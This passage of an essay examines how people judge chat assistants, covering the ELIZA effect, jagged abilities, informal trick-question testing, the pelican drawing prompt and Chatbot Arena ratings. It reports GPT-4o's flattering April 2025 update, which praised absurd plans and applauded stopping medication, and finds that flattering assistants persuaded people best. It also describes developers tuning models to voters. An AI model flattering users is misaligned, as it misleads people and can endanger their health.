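The ELIZA effect explains a good part of Blake Lemoine's reaction to LaMDA, but less of the excitement about ChatGPT and GPT-4. Almost everything in ELIZA's replies came from the user or the script's writer, whereas ChatGPT could supply facts and working code that the user did not have. Shrager suggests that modern language models are strikingly like ELIZA because they seem to understand only briefly and get lost when the conversation changes direction. This was too harsh even for the models of 2023. GPT-4, for example, could put a missing horn back on its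 drawing of a unicorn, which it could not have done just by rearranging the user's words.

Weizenbaum also described the opposite error. Once someone explains a program's workings, he wrote, the observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf for intelligent things to the one for curiosities. This was fair for ELIZA, because its rules determine everything it can do. Some people dismissed ChatGPT in the same way when they learned that it predicts the next token. But that describes how engineers trained the network, not what the network learned to do in order to predict well.

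### Good language without good thinking

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (2024), by Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and their co-authors, describes the problem more precisely by distinguishing two kinds of language skill. Formal skill is knowledge of the language itself, including its grammar and which words go together. Functional skill is the ability to use language to get something done, which also requires reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation, and working out what other people want.

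Brain research gives the distinction some support. The areas that process language are largely separate from those active in arithmetic or logical problems, and some people who have lost most of their language after a stroke can still calculate or play chess. But in ordinary conversation we meet language and thinking together, so we treat one as a sign of the other. Mahowald and colleagues thought this led some people to take good language as proof of good thinking, and others to take bad thinking as proof that a model had learned nothing important about language. They believed the models had come close to human formal skill in English but remained patchy in functional skill.

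ChatGPT explained that 103 is not prime because 3 and 101 both divide it. The explanation is grammatical, confident and organized like a correct argument, but 3 times 101 is 303. A pupil who made this mistake would probably also hesitate or express it clumsily, and a teacher would notice, but ChatGPT's answer gave no such warning.

The boundary between the two skills is not sharp. A reader needs to know something about trophies and suitcases, as well as English, to tell what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Developers have also improved assistants' functional skill considerably since 2023. Fluency is now useless for comparing chat assistants, because strong and weak ones both have it.

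### From a few answers to a general ability

A user who ignores the style and checks whether the answers are right still has to generalize from them. This is fairly safe with people. Someone who can solve a differential equation can almost certainly add fractions, because hardly anyone learns the first without the second.

Test designers express this idea in a simple model. Each person i has an ability aᵢ, each task j has a difficulty dⱼ, and the chance of success rises with the difference:

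P(person i succeeds at task j) = f(aᵢ − dⱼ)

A success on a hard task suggests that the test taker's ability, a, is high, which makes success on every easier task likely. A failure on an easy task suggests that a is low. Both conclusions depend on the tasks having the same order of difficulty for everyone taking the test.

Chat assistants have jagged abilities, meaning that they do well on some tasks but fail at others that people find easier. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, mention that ChatGPT passed an operations management course from an MBA programme but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". The miscount is less odd given that the model receives tokens rather than single letters. They also gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to people and to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and the people 67%,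 but ChatGPT did worse than people on the problems they found easy, and how hard a problem was for people did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

This result comes from an old model, and newer assistants would solve far more of the problems. Dreyfuss and Raux then asked other people to predict ChatGPT's answers. The participants expected it to fail more often on problems that are hard for humans, although the link was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's answers. When they saw ChatGPT fail an easy problem, they lowered their expectations more than when it failed a hard one. They were applying assumptions about human ability that did not fit ChatGPT.

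### Why a better model can do worse in use

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, looked at what follows when people use such inferences to decide which jobs to give a model. A benchmark fixes the questions in advance. In ordinary use people choose them, and their choice depends on the impression the model has made. Vafa and colleagues wrote the resulting performance as

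Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

where h(x | f) is the share of the time that people give question x to model f, and t is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not.

They illustrated the consequence with two imaginary models. The weaker one can do only arithmetic. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which is easier. After a short trial, a user learns that the weaker model is only good for arithmetic, gives it nothing else and gets no wrong answers. The same user sees the stronger model do multivariable calculus and trusts it with all three subjects. If the subjects come up equally often, a third of its answers are wrong, even though it can answer every question that the weaker model can.

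The researchers ran an online survey to find out how people generalize. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two well-known benchmarks, covering subjects from law to logical puzzles. In a pilot, most randomly paired questions caused no revision, so the researchers ran the main survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, so they could include more of those in the next. They collected 18,972 examples.

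The revisions followed a pattern that BERT could learn. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's minds and one that had not, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the earlier answer was right. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. Over a large random sample of pairs, BERT's predicted chance of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

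Vafa and colleagues then compared BERT's estimates of what people would believe with the actual answers of eight models. If a person would have confidence b in an answer, the model scores b when the answer is right and α(1 − b) when it is wrong, where α represents how serious mistakes are. The researchers rescale the total to lie between 0 and 1. A person should rely on the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99.

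At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, and a small model called Alpaca had the worst, 0.466. At the 99% threshold the order reversed, with Alpaca first at 0.392 and GPT-4 last at 0.379. Wrong answers carry almost all the weight at that threshold, so each score is roughly how much people would have doubted the model's wrong answers, on average. GPT-4 answered more questions correctly, which made people more confident in the answers it later got wrong.

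The reversal is small. A difference of 0.013, calculated from 500 sampled pairs of questions, is weak evidence, and GPT-4 still led at the 90% threshold. The beliefs were also BERT's predictions, and no participant actually chose jobs for a model. By these estimates, people would have been roughly 60% confident in either model's wrong answers, which seems more important. GPT-4's mistakes were no easier to anticipate than Alpaca's, even though GPT-4 was much more capable.

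### Evidence from other experiments

Other researchers have found similar habits using different methods. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants guessed their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose AI systems that matched the human partners' accuracy on each topic. Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points on average, and another person to beat them by only 0.8.

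Participants also expected the AI's scores on the four topics to rise and fall together far more than a person's would. Even those who saw the real scores after every set continued to expect this. Kelly and colleagues call it a "general intelligence" bias. It matters for claims about AGI because it means people assume a machine's abilities are general before they have evidence of it. The experiment used question-answering models older than ChatGPT, and participants never conversed with them, so the bias may be weaker or stronger in real use.

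*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment in which people predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in a series of decision problems. Their average predictions were much closer to the choices people make than to GPT-4o's. On a scale where 0 means that the average prediction matched the average human choice and 1 means that it matched GPT-4o's, the results lay between 0.08 and 0.20.

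Expecting human-like errors can also make people underrate a system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice, though most of its answers were very useful. If someone asks which car seat to buy, for example, an answer about where in the car to install the seat and an answer about the best brand of baby food are both useless, but the second seems much stupider. Among parents who saw the stupider kind of mistake, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw equally useless but more understandable mistakes.

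The effect has limits. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) describes experiments in which people rated an AI system that looks for people in images. Participants objected mainly to the failure itself. Their ratings fell by about 30 points when the system missed a barely visible person, and by only about 12 more when it missed someone a human would easily have spotted.

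People can learn to judge a jagged system more accurately, but slowly. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants decided 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or an AI. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard ones. 55% of participants ended up with this policy when the AI had a name and typed out its answers like ChatGPT, compared with 73% when the same AI appeared as an anonymous "black box". The groups had fewer than 60 people each, but the result suggests that the human manner of chat assistants makes their abilities harder to judge.

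Specialists make these inferences too. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns behavioural researchers that they may expect a model that answers like people on one task to do the same on related tasks, as a person would. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) adds that AI experts are under pressure to show that they understand their systems, and that comparing a system to a human mind gives them an easy explanation.

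### What twenty good answers can establish

Suppose a careful user avoids all these mistakes, sticks to one kind of question and checks every answer. Twenty correct answers in a row would impress most people. But if the assistant fails with probability p each time, the chance of 20 successes is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the run leaves open at 95% confidence:

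p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

An assistant that fails about 14% of the time would still answer 20 questions in a row correctly about once in 20 trials. If it got one of the 20 wrong, its failure rate could be as high as about 22% by the same standard. An assistant with a 14% chance of failing each step of a ten-step job would get through all ten only 22% of the time.

| Correct answers in a row | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
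|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Few casual users ever put 299 comparable questions to an assistant, and the calculation overstates how much the questions they do ask can show. It assumes that the questions are a random sample of the work the user cares about, but people ask about a few familiar subjects in their habitual wording. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) cites an analysis in which early ChatGPT's answers to various questions about facts and meanings changed between 20% and 40% of the time after slight rewording. The calculation also assumes that the user catches every error. A user who notices only half the errors and sees none in 20 answers can rule out only failure rates above about 28%.

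Shared screenshots make the sample far larger, but they also distort it. If an assistant solves some kind of puzzle exactly half the time, and enthusiasts are ten times as likely to post a success as a failure, about 91% of their posts will show successes. Among sceptics with the opposite habit, about 9% will. The two groups will form opposite opinions of the same program even if every screenshot is genuine. More screenshots will not help, because the proportion depends on what people choose to post.

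Rare successes are also easy to find when many people are looking. If 1,000 users each try something that works one time in 100, about ten will succeed, and people who see only one of those successes have no way of knowing that about 990 other attempts failed.

### Enthusiasm, disappointment and old memories

People's impressions of a model change even when the model stays the same. In a podcast, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), John Schulman, who led the work on human feedback behind ChatGPT, described a recurring cycle. People are so impressed by a new model that they call it AGI, but then they use it and "it starts to feel dumb after a month or so".

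Schulman's explanation was that each new model catches up with people in some areas, but weaknesses such as poor judgement or an inability to check its own work still limit what anyone can get done with it. Sampling probably contributes too, because in the first days people try what the developer advertised and the prompts the previous model failed on, where the improvement is likely to be greatest. Over a month of ordinary work, they use the model for a wider range of tasks.

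Another guest, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra, saw a similar pattern in the history of AI. People expected a machine that could win at chess or solve hard math problems to be amazing in general, but each time the effect was smaller than they had imagined.

The disappointment may be no more accurate than the enthusiasm, because after a month users take the successes for granted and remember the failures. Each cycle also begins with a more capable model, so users can be disappointed repeatedly while models improve rapidly. When Patel asked what technical reason might explain a world without superintelligent machines in 2036, Schulman brought up the cycle and said it was hard to predict how many more times it would repeat.

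Longer use improves a person's judgement of an assistant only if they find out which answers were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five difficult questions, mostly on physics and probability, with an AI assistant. For the first four questions, the researchers instructed some assistants always to argue for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time on the fifth question and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference the researchers did not treat as meaningful, so participants had not learned from the first four conversations whether their assistant was reliable. The most persuasive assistants tended to flatter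 people, which training on user ratings can encourage.

Many people make the opposite error and judge AI by an outdated system. In *The Three AI Pills* (August 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that most people have used only ChatGPT, for trivial purposes, and hold "years old memories of its failings". He wrote that they dismiss AI because it once directed them to a closed shop or recommended the wrong number of pizzas. Mowshowitz expects superintelligence within our lifetimes and gives no figures for how common this attitude is, but his explanation is plausible, because someone who gave up on ChatGPT in January 2023 has had no reason to update an opinion that was reasonable at the time.

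People's impressions also depended on which model they could use. From March 2023, people who paid for ChatGPT could use GPT-4, while those on the free version still had GPT-3.5. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. Two friends could therefore disagree about ChatGPT that spring even if both described their own experience accurately.

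### What ordinary use can reveal

Casual impressions are still useful, because nobody can write a benchmark for everything people do with a chat assistant. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a business owner who wants help answering clients' emails. No standard test covers that owner's clients, but the owner can read a week of drafts and judge whether they are good enough. This tests exactly the ability the owner needs, though it supports no conclusion about any other job.

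Ordinary use also reveals faults that nobody would have designed a benchmark to find, such as Bing Chat continuing to give the year as 2022 after a user corrected it. Millions of people using a system for their own purposes will try more combinations of requests than any team of testers.

The experiments also give some reason for optimism about users. Kelly and colleagues found that people noticed differences between an AI system's stronger and weaker topics, though they underestimated the size of those differences. In the study by Jones and colleagues, people who learned the right answers soon became wary of the assistant that misled them. Programmers get this kind of feedback all day because their code either runs or crashes, so they can judge an assistant's programming better than most people can judge its medical advice.

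## Informal testing: trick questions, private prompts and user votes

To get more than an impression of a chat assistant, people wrote questions to expose a particular weakness, or gave each new model the same odd task and compared the results. Critics put the best-known questions to GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, and readers have argued ever since about what its answers proved.

### Nonsense questions

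In a 2022 essay for The Economist, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described questions that he and his colleague David Bender had invented for GPT-3. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and GPT-3 answered October 2016. According to GPT-3, fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and a violin breaks into four parts if a jelly bean lands on it. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless" because GPT-3 gave no sign that it was babbling. He thought most users never noticed this because they asked easy questions whose answers were in public text.

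*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, showed that GPT-3 rejected nonsense questions after a single instruction to answer them with "yo be real". GPT-3 had apparently been able to recognize at least some of them all along, but had answered them because an answer usually follows a question in ordinary text. One silly answer in a conversation also made the next more likely, so the order of the questions mattered.

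The instruction worked less well when other people tried it. One reader found that GPT-3 also answered "yo be real" when asked who President Harding's great-grandparents were, a sensible question with an obscure answer. Another reader asked the same question with the same instruction and got invented names. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, allowed "I don't know" as a third answer. GPT-3 correctly dismissed his question about the prophet Amos's pet lobster, but answered "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet.

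Another objection was that the instruction gave GPT-3 a large hint. Suppose one question in 10,000 in ordinary text is nonsense. To become 80% sure that a particular question is nonsense, a reader needs evidence about 40,000 times as likely to occur in a nonsense question as in a sensible one. After a warning that some questions are nonsense, the starting probability might be one in three, and evidence only 8 times as likely is enough. An unusual pair of words, such as "Obama" and "prime number", could provide that evidence even if GPT-3 didn't understand the question. Someone who knows what a bridge is can reject the Egyptian question without a warning.

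Neither side ran a trial on a long mixed list that counted both the nonsense questions GPT-3 accepted and the sensible ones it rejected. One of the original questions also had an answer. Hofstadter and Bender had asked for the record for walking across the English Channel, and a LessWrong reader pointed out that an asylum seeker had walked through the tunnel in about 11 hours. When ChatGPT came out that November, another reader reported that it handled the nonsense questions without any special instruction.

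The dispute was about elicitation, which means the prompting, tools and attempts a tester uses to draw out what a system can do. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and a GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. A tester who had tried only the plain version would have badly underrated the model. A failure may therefore result from a poor prompt, and a success can overstate the model's ability if the answer was in its training data.

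### Retesting published failures

In August 2020, Davis and Gary Marcus published the most disputed list of failures, a set of six in MIT Technology Review. One prompt described a thirsty person with a bad cold who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 tests behind the article: 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Marcus and Davis warned that these totals were "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be difficult and tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They then dropped every prompt the game handled sensibly, without keeping a record. Like Borji's archive of ChatGPT's mistakes, the list therefore can't show how often the model failed in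 ordinary use.

The verdict from an informal test can depend heavily on temperature, a setting that most users never see. It controls how readily the program picks a less probable token, and at zero the program always picks the most probable one. In one prompt, a child's mother was in Barcelona and the father was in Tokyo at the time of the birth. GPT-3 placed the birth in Barcelona at temperature zero and in Tokyo at a higher setting, so a critic and an admirer could each have published a real answer that supported their view.

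In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, argued that larger models would overcome such failures. He gave the six published prompts to a newer GPT-3, which answered four well, one doubtfully and one badly. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, then ran 80 examples from the full list on the same version. They counted 50% as successes, compared with 45% in 2020. Some answers had got worse. When asked how many frogs remain on a log if two of six leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but five in 2022.

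The two results differ so much partly because Alexander retested only failures. Suppose a model never changes and answers each of 100 questions correctly half the time, at random. If someone repeats only the 50 or so questions it got wrong, it will get about 25 of them right and seem to have improved greatly. Retesting the successes as well would reveal about 25 new failures.

The full count also had a weakness, since it depended on strict grading. In one story, a diner had a bowl of soup but no spoon. GPT-3 sensibly suggested asking the waiter for a spoon, but added that the diner could ask for a fork or a straw if there were none. Davis and Marcus marked this answer as a failure. They acknowledged that the newer model's mistakes were subtler and that it gave far fewer bizarre answers, an improvement that the percentages mostly don't reflect.

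*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a LessWrong post of March 2023, reported that GPT-4 correctly answered all 15 of the Marcus problems in Alexander's essay. Readers asked whether the problems had been in its training data. One pointed out that the web pages with these prompts printed GPT-3's wrong endings, so a program that copied them would have repeated the mistakes. Another tried a couple of reworded versions and got equally good answers. But OpenAI could have trained GPT-4 on corrected answers, and outsiders had no way to check.

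The same suspicion had come up a year earlier. The economist Gary Smith got GPT-3 to answer that walking downstairs backwards with closed eyes was safe. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) discusses how his published questions later began to get the same sensible answer every time. Someone at OpenAI might have corrected those answers individually. But the company had also made models tuned on human feedback its default in January 2022, which could have improved the answers without anyone singling out Smith's questions.

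In 2020 Marcus took similar mistakes by GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, as a sign that it was time to invest in different approaches. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a post of February 2025, went through his successive lists of failures and found that later models had solved most of the problems. Such lists are good evidence about the systems tested but have been poor evidence about their successors. Marcus's defenders can fairly reply that nobody has a complete list of what human intelligence involves, so if people keep finding important things that each new model can't do, they have good reason to keep saying that AGI hasn't arrived.

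### Altered versions of famous tasks

Altering a task can show whether a model solved the original from memory. The clearest early case concerned theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. Psychologists test it in children with stories about false beliefs. In a typical story, someone moves an object while its owner is out of the room, and the child has to say where the owner will look for it. In February 2023 Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that the latest GPT-3 solved 93% of such tasks, about as many as nine-year-olds do, and suggested that the ability had emerged spontaneously as models got better at language.

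Marcus and Davis replied in an essay for Communications of the ACM that these are among the most famous experiments in developmental psychology. Scientific articles had cited the two original papers more than 11,000 times, and at least seven Wikipedia articles discussed the experiments. GPT-3's training data almost certainly included some of this material, which three-year-olds have not read. In a version with a bookmark instead of a toy, Mark moves Anne's bookmark while she is away. ChatGPT missed that Anne would expect to find it where she had left it, and added that she should start reading from the page where Mark had put it.

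The Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman altered the stories more systematically in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed the bag was full of chocolate. The change reversed the right answer and made the task easier for an attentive person, so giving the old answer was a strong sign that the model was following the original story.

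| Familiar version | Altered version | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The ability extends at least as far as the alteration |
| Right | Wrong | The system relied on the familiar version |
| Wrong | Wrong | The system lacks the ability, or the prompt failed to bring it out |
| Wrong | Right | Chance, or a fault in the familiar version |

Kosinski took the criticism into account in the version he published in 2024. He wrote 40 new false-belief tasks, each with matched controls in which the character's belief was true, and added reversed versions of all the stories. A model had to get all eight stories right to pass a task. The GPT-3.5 models passed 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 passed 75%, about the level of six-year-olds. So Ullman was right about GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 still showed the ability under the stricter test.

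Later altered tasks exposed different weaknesses. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) used short stories, such as one in which Mary picks up a closed can of crisps with mould inside and walks to the till. GPT-4o could usually tell that Mary didn't know about the mould, but it correctly predicted what characters would do next only 49.5% of the time. This rose to 93.5% when the researchers reminded it of its earlier answer and prompted it to reason about what the character knew.

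Altered versions of famous riddles still misled some models in 2025. In *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning*, Soffer and colleagues changed the old riddle about a surgeon who cannot operate on a boy because he is her son. Their version plainly stated that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother. A person who knows the riddle and reads quickly might make the same mistake, so the error alone does not distinguish machines from people. It would still matter to a doctor who relies on an assistant to notice the unusual detail in a case.

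Ullman's own alterations have been public since 2023, so each new model needs new ones.

### The pelican on a bicycle

Simon Willison, the programmer who collected Bing Chat's mistakes, has given new models the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle" since October 2024. SVG is a format that describes a picture as shapes and coordinates, so the task resembles the unicorn drawing that Microsoft's researchers requested from GPT-4. Willison publishes the results, so he has a record of many models' attempts at the same task, which a casual user lacks.

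The prompt became famous, and people asked whether developers trained for it. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, answered that developers who did so would get caught, because he would test a suspiciously good model on other animals and vehicles. Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, ran this test on seven models. He combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts, and each model drew each prompt three times, for a total of 1,008 pictures. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored the animal, vehicle and action in each picture from 1 to 5.

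Pelicans on bicycles ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. The ranking alone is weak evidence, because a pelican may be harder to draw than a cat. Castillo therefore used all seven models' results to estimate how hard each combination was, then checked whether any model did better on pelicans, on bicycles or on the two together than its other drawings predicted. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 had the largest advantage on the exact combination, but it was only 0.35 points and could have been due to chance. One of the 21 comparisons passed the usual threshold for significance, about as many as chance alone would produce.

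Castillo's margins of error averaged 0.6 points either way, so he could have missed the effect of a modest amount of special training. His test also could not detect whether a developer had trained a model on SVG drawing in general, which he noted Google openly does. But that training would also make the model better at drawing otters on scooters, so someone who wants drawings has no reason to object to it.

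A test can measure less than people hope even when models haven't cheated on it. For about 18 months, the models that drew better pelicans were mostly the more useful ones. Then in April 2026 a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 small enough to run on a laptop drew a better pelican than Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.7. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican than Claude Opus*, Willison (2026) tried a secret spare prompt, a flamingo on a unicycle, and again preferred Qwen's picture, so Qwen apparently hadn't just memorized a pelican. But Willison very much doubted that the small model was the more useful of the two, so the drawings no longer tracked usefulness.

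The drawings also vary with the settings. In November 2026 Willison (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for a pelican at five levels of reasoning effort. The second-highest level gave the best picture. The highest used 128,000 tokens on thinking and returned no picture, so a tester who had tried only that level would have recorded a failure. By then most leading models drew good pelicans, and Willison had added a harder prompt for an animation in which the city of Yonkers stands up as a giant robot and stomps around New York.

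### How to run a sound informal test

Castillo spent about $80 on his experiment, but a smaller one costs almost nothing. A tester might suspect, for example, that an assistant solves family puzzles only when the wording is familiar. ChatGPT seemed to do this when it counted the children in one family correctly but failed on a nearly identical puzzle.

1. State the prediction before running anything, including the result that would count against it. If the assistant relies on familiar wording, it should do much worse on new versions. If it does about equally well on both, the tester's suspicion was wrong.
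2. Write matched variants. Some should change the names and numbers and keep the reasoning, and at least one should change the answer. In the puzzle about Mr. Smith's four daughters, for instance, taking away the brother changes the answer from five to four. Marcus and Davis also recommend posing the puzzle in another language and avoiding tricks that would fool a ten-year-old.
3. Run every version several times, each in a new conversation and with the same settings. If the claim is that the assistant cannot do something, give it a fair chance, with room to work through the steps and any tools that users would have.
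4. Put the same questions to people who don't know the purpose of the test. Many people answer "toast" when asked what goes into a toaster, and a LessWrong reader found that GPT-3 answered "bread". Without human answers, a tester can mistake a confusing question for a weakness of the machine.
5. Keep every result. Davis (2022), in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, set a good example by admitting that his selection was "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and that he had left out about ten correct answers to one story.

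If the assistant solves the familiar puzzle in 19 of 20 runs and the variants in 18 of 20, the suspicion was probably wrong. If it still solves the familiar puzzle 19 times but the variants only 8 times, the suspicion was probably right. If it solves each version only 8 times, it is unreliable at these puzzles for some other reason, and a single screenshot of either version could have supported any conclusion. Twenty runs still leave a wide margin of error, and the result applies to family puzzles, not to reasoning in general.

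### From votes to ratings

One person can carefully test only a few skills. Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in the spring of 2023, lets the public choose the prompts instead. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them or declares a tie. The site reveals the names only after the vote, so a famous brand does not influence the choice. Because visitors write their own prompts, developers cannot simply train a model to memorize a fixed list of answers.

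Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, described how the site turned some 240,000 votes into a ranking. They used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. Each model gets a rating R, and the probability that voters prefer model A to model B depends only on the gap:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56, so A wins 1/1.56 of the votes, or about 64%. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 91%. A lead of five points, which can be the gap between adjacent models on a leaderboard, gives 50.7%.

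A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If A wins 640 of 1,000 votes against B, the best-fitting gap is 400 × log₁₀(640/360), or 100 points. If B leads C by another 100, the formula predicts that A would win about 76% of votes against C, even if the two have never been compared directly. The prediction assumes that one number per model is enough to describe voters' preferences. Real preferences can violate this assumption, for instance when A's style annoys the people who like C's.

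Arena ratings use the same formula that OpenAI used to train its reward model, but on a different scale. A two-point lead in the reward model's score corresponds to about 347 Arena points. A leaderboard built from votes therefore measures something very close to what developers already train their models to produce.

Chiang and colleagues compared the crowd's votes with the judgments of experts, who looked facts up before deciding. The crowd agreed with the experts 72% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other somewhat more often. That is respectable for anonymous volunteers, but a careful check would still have reversed many of their votes.

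### What wins a vote

Longer answers win more votes. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), the Arena's researchers added measures of style to the rating formula, including the difference in length between two answers and their use of headings, lists and bold type, so that the ratings would reflect only what style did not explain. Of these measures, length had by far the largest effect. The correction lowered the rankings of GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, and raised that of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

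The correction is useful but can go too far. Some answers are long because they are thorough, and the calculation can't fully distinguish voters who value the extra content from those who are impressed by the length. It also misses some kinds of charm, such as a friendly tone or a compliment, which add few words and no headings.

Meta's Llama 4 showed in April 2025 how much a developer could gain by tailoring a model to voters. Meta announced that its Maverick model had scored 1417, putting it second in the Arena. The entry was an "experimental chat version" that gave long, chatty answers full of emoji and differed from the model people could download. The Arena's operators published more than 2,000 of its contests and said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model for human preference. When they added the version Meta had released, it ranked 32nd.

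Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) argued that the problem went beyond one company. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could withhold the scores of variants they did not publish. Choosing the best of many variants raises the reported score even when all are equally good. If the scores of 27 equally good models vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average.

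Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. To measure how much this data helps, they trained a model on different mixtures. On a test built from Arena prompts, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. The model did not improve on a standard test of academic knowledge, so the gain was probably specific to what Arena users ask and like.

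The operators disputed some of the figures. They replied that they had described private testing publicly since March 2024, that every developer could submit models, and that a developer who chose to submit fewer had not been treated unfairly. They also pointed out that votes keep arriving after a model's release. These new votes gradually reduce the effect of luck, but a model that developers have tuned to voters' preferences will go on winning votes.

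### Flattery

An example from the same month had more serious consequences. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had, and the new version flattered people. Users posted replies in which it praised absurd business plans and applauded a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Each reply may have pleased the person who rated it, but the harm became obvious only when people saw many replies together or thought about what the advice would lead to.

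Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new version. Some expert testers, however, had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it on the strength of the test and trial results, and later called this the wrong decision. It had no test for flattery at that stage, so the informal judgement of a few experienced people was the only evidence of the fault.

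### What a rating measures

Chatbot Arena became a company, LMArena, in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. It now corrects for style by default and ranks models separately for uses such as programming, search and images. It also sells evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks, so it has reasons both to please them and to protect its reputation for fairness.

Separate rankings help because a single rating averages the results on whatever visitors happen to ask. A model leads its rival by 100 points if it wins 64% of votes on every kind of prompt, or if it wins 90% on half the prompts and 38% on the other half. In the second case, someone whose work falls into the weaker half would be better off with the rival. The ratings also compare models only with one another, not with human ability, so the leader's score would be the same whether the leader was close to general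 intelligence or only slightly better than a weak field.

Votes measure which answers people prefer, on prompts they choose and after as much checking as they choose to do. That is close to what matters to the developer of a general chat assistant. Votes are weaker evidence of ability on tasks where voters cannot recognize a good answer, including much of the expert work that a claim of AGI has to cover.

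## The Turing test as an experiment

In a Turing test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. Each verdict is either right or wrong, unlike a vote on Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose the answer they prefer. Researchers have run the test many times since ChatGPT came out, with conflicting results. In some experiments judges picked the machine as the human more often than they picked the real person, and in others they identified the machine correctly almost every time.

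### Turing's game and his forecast

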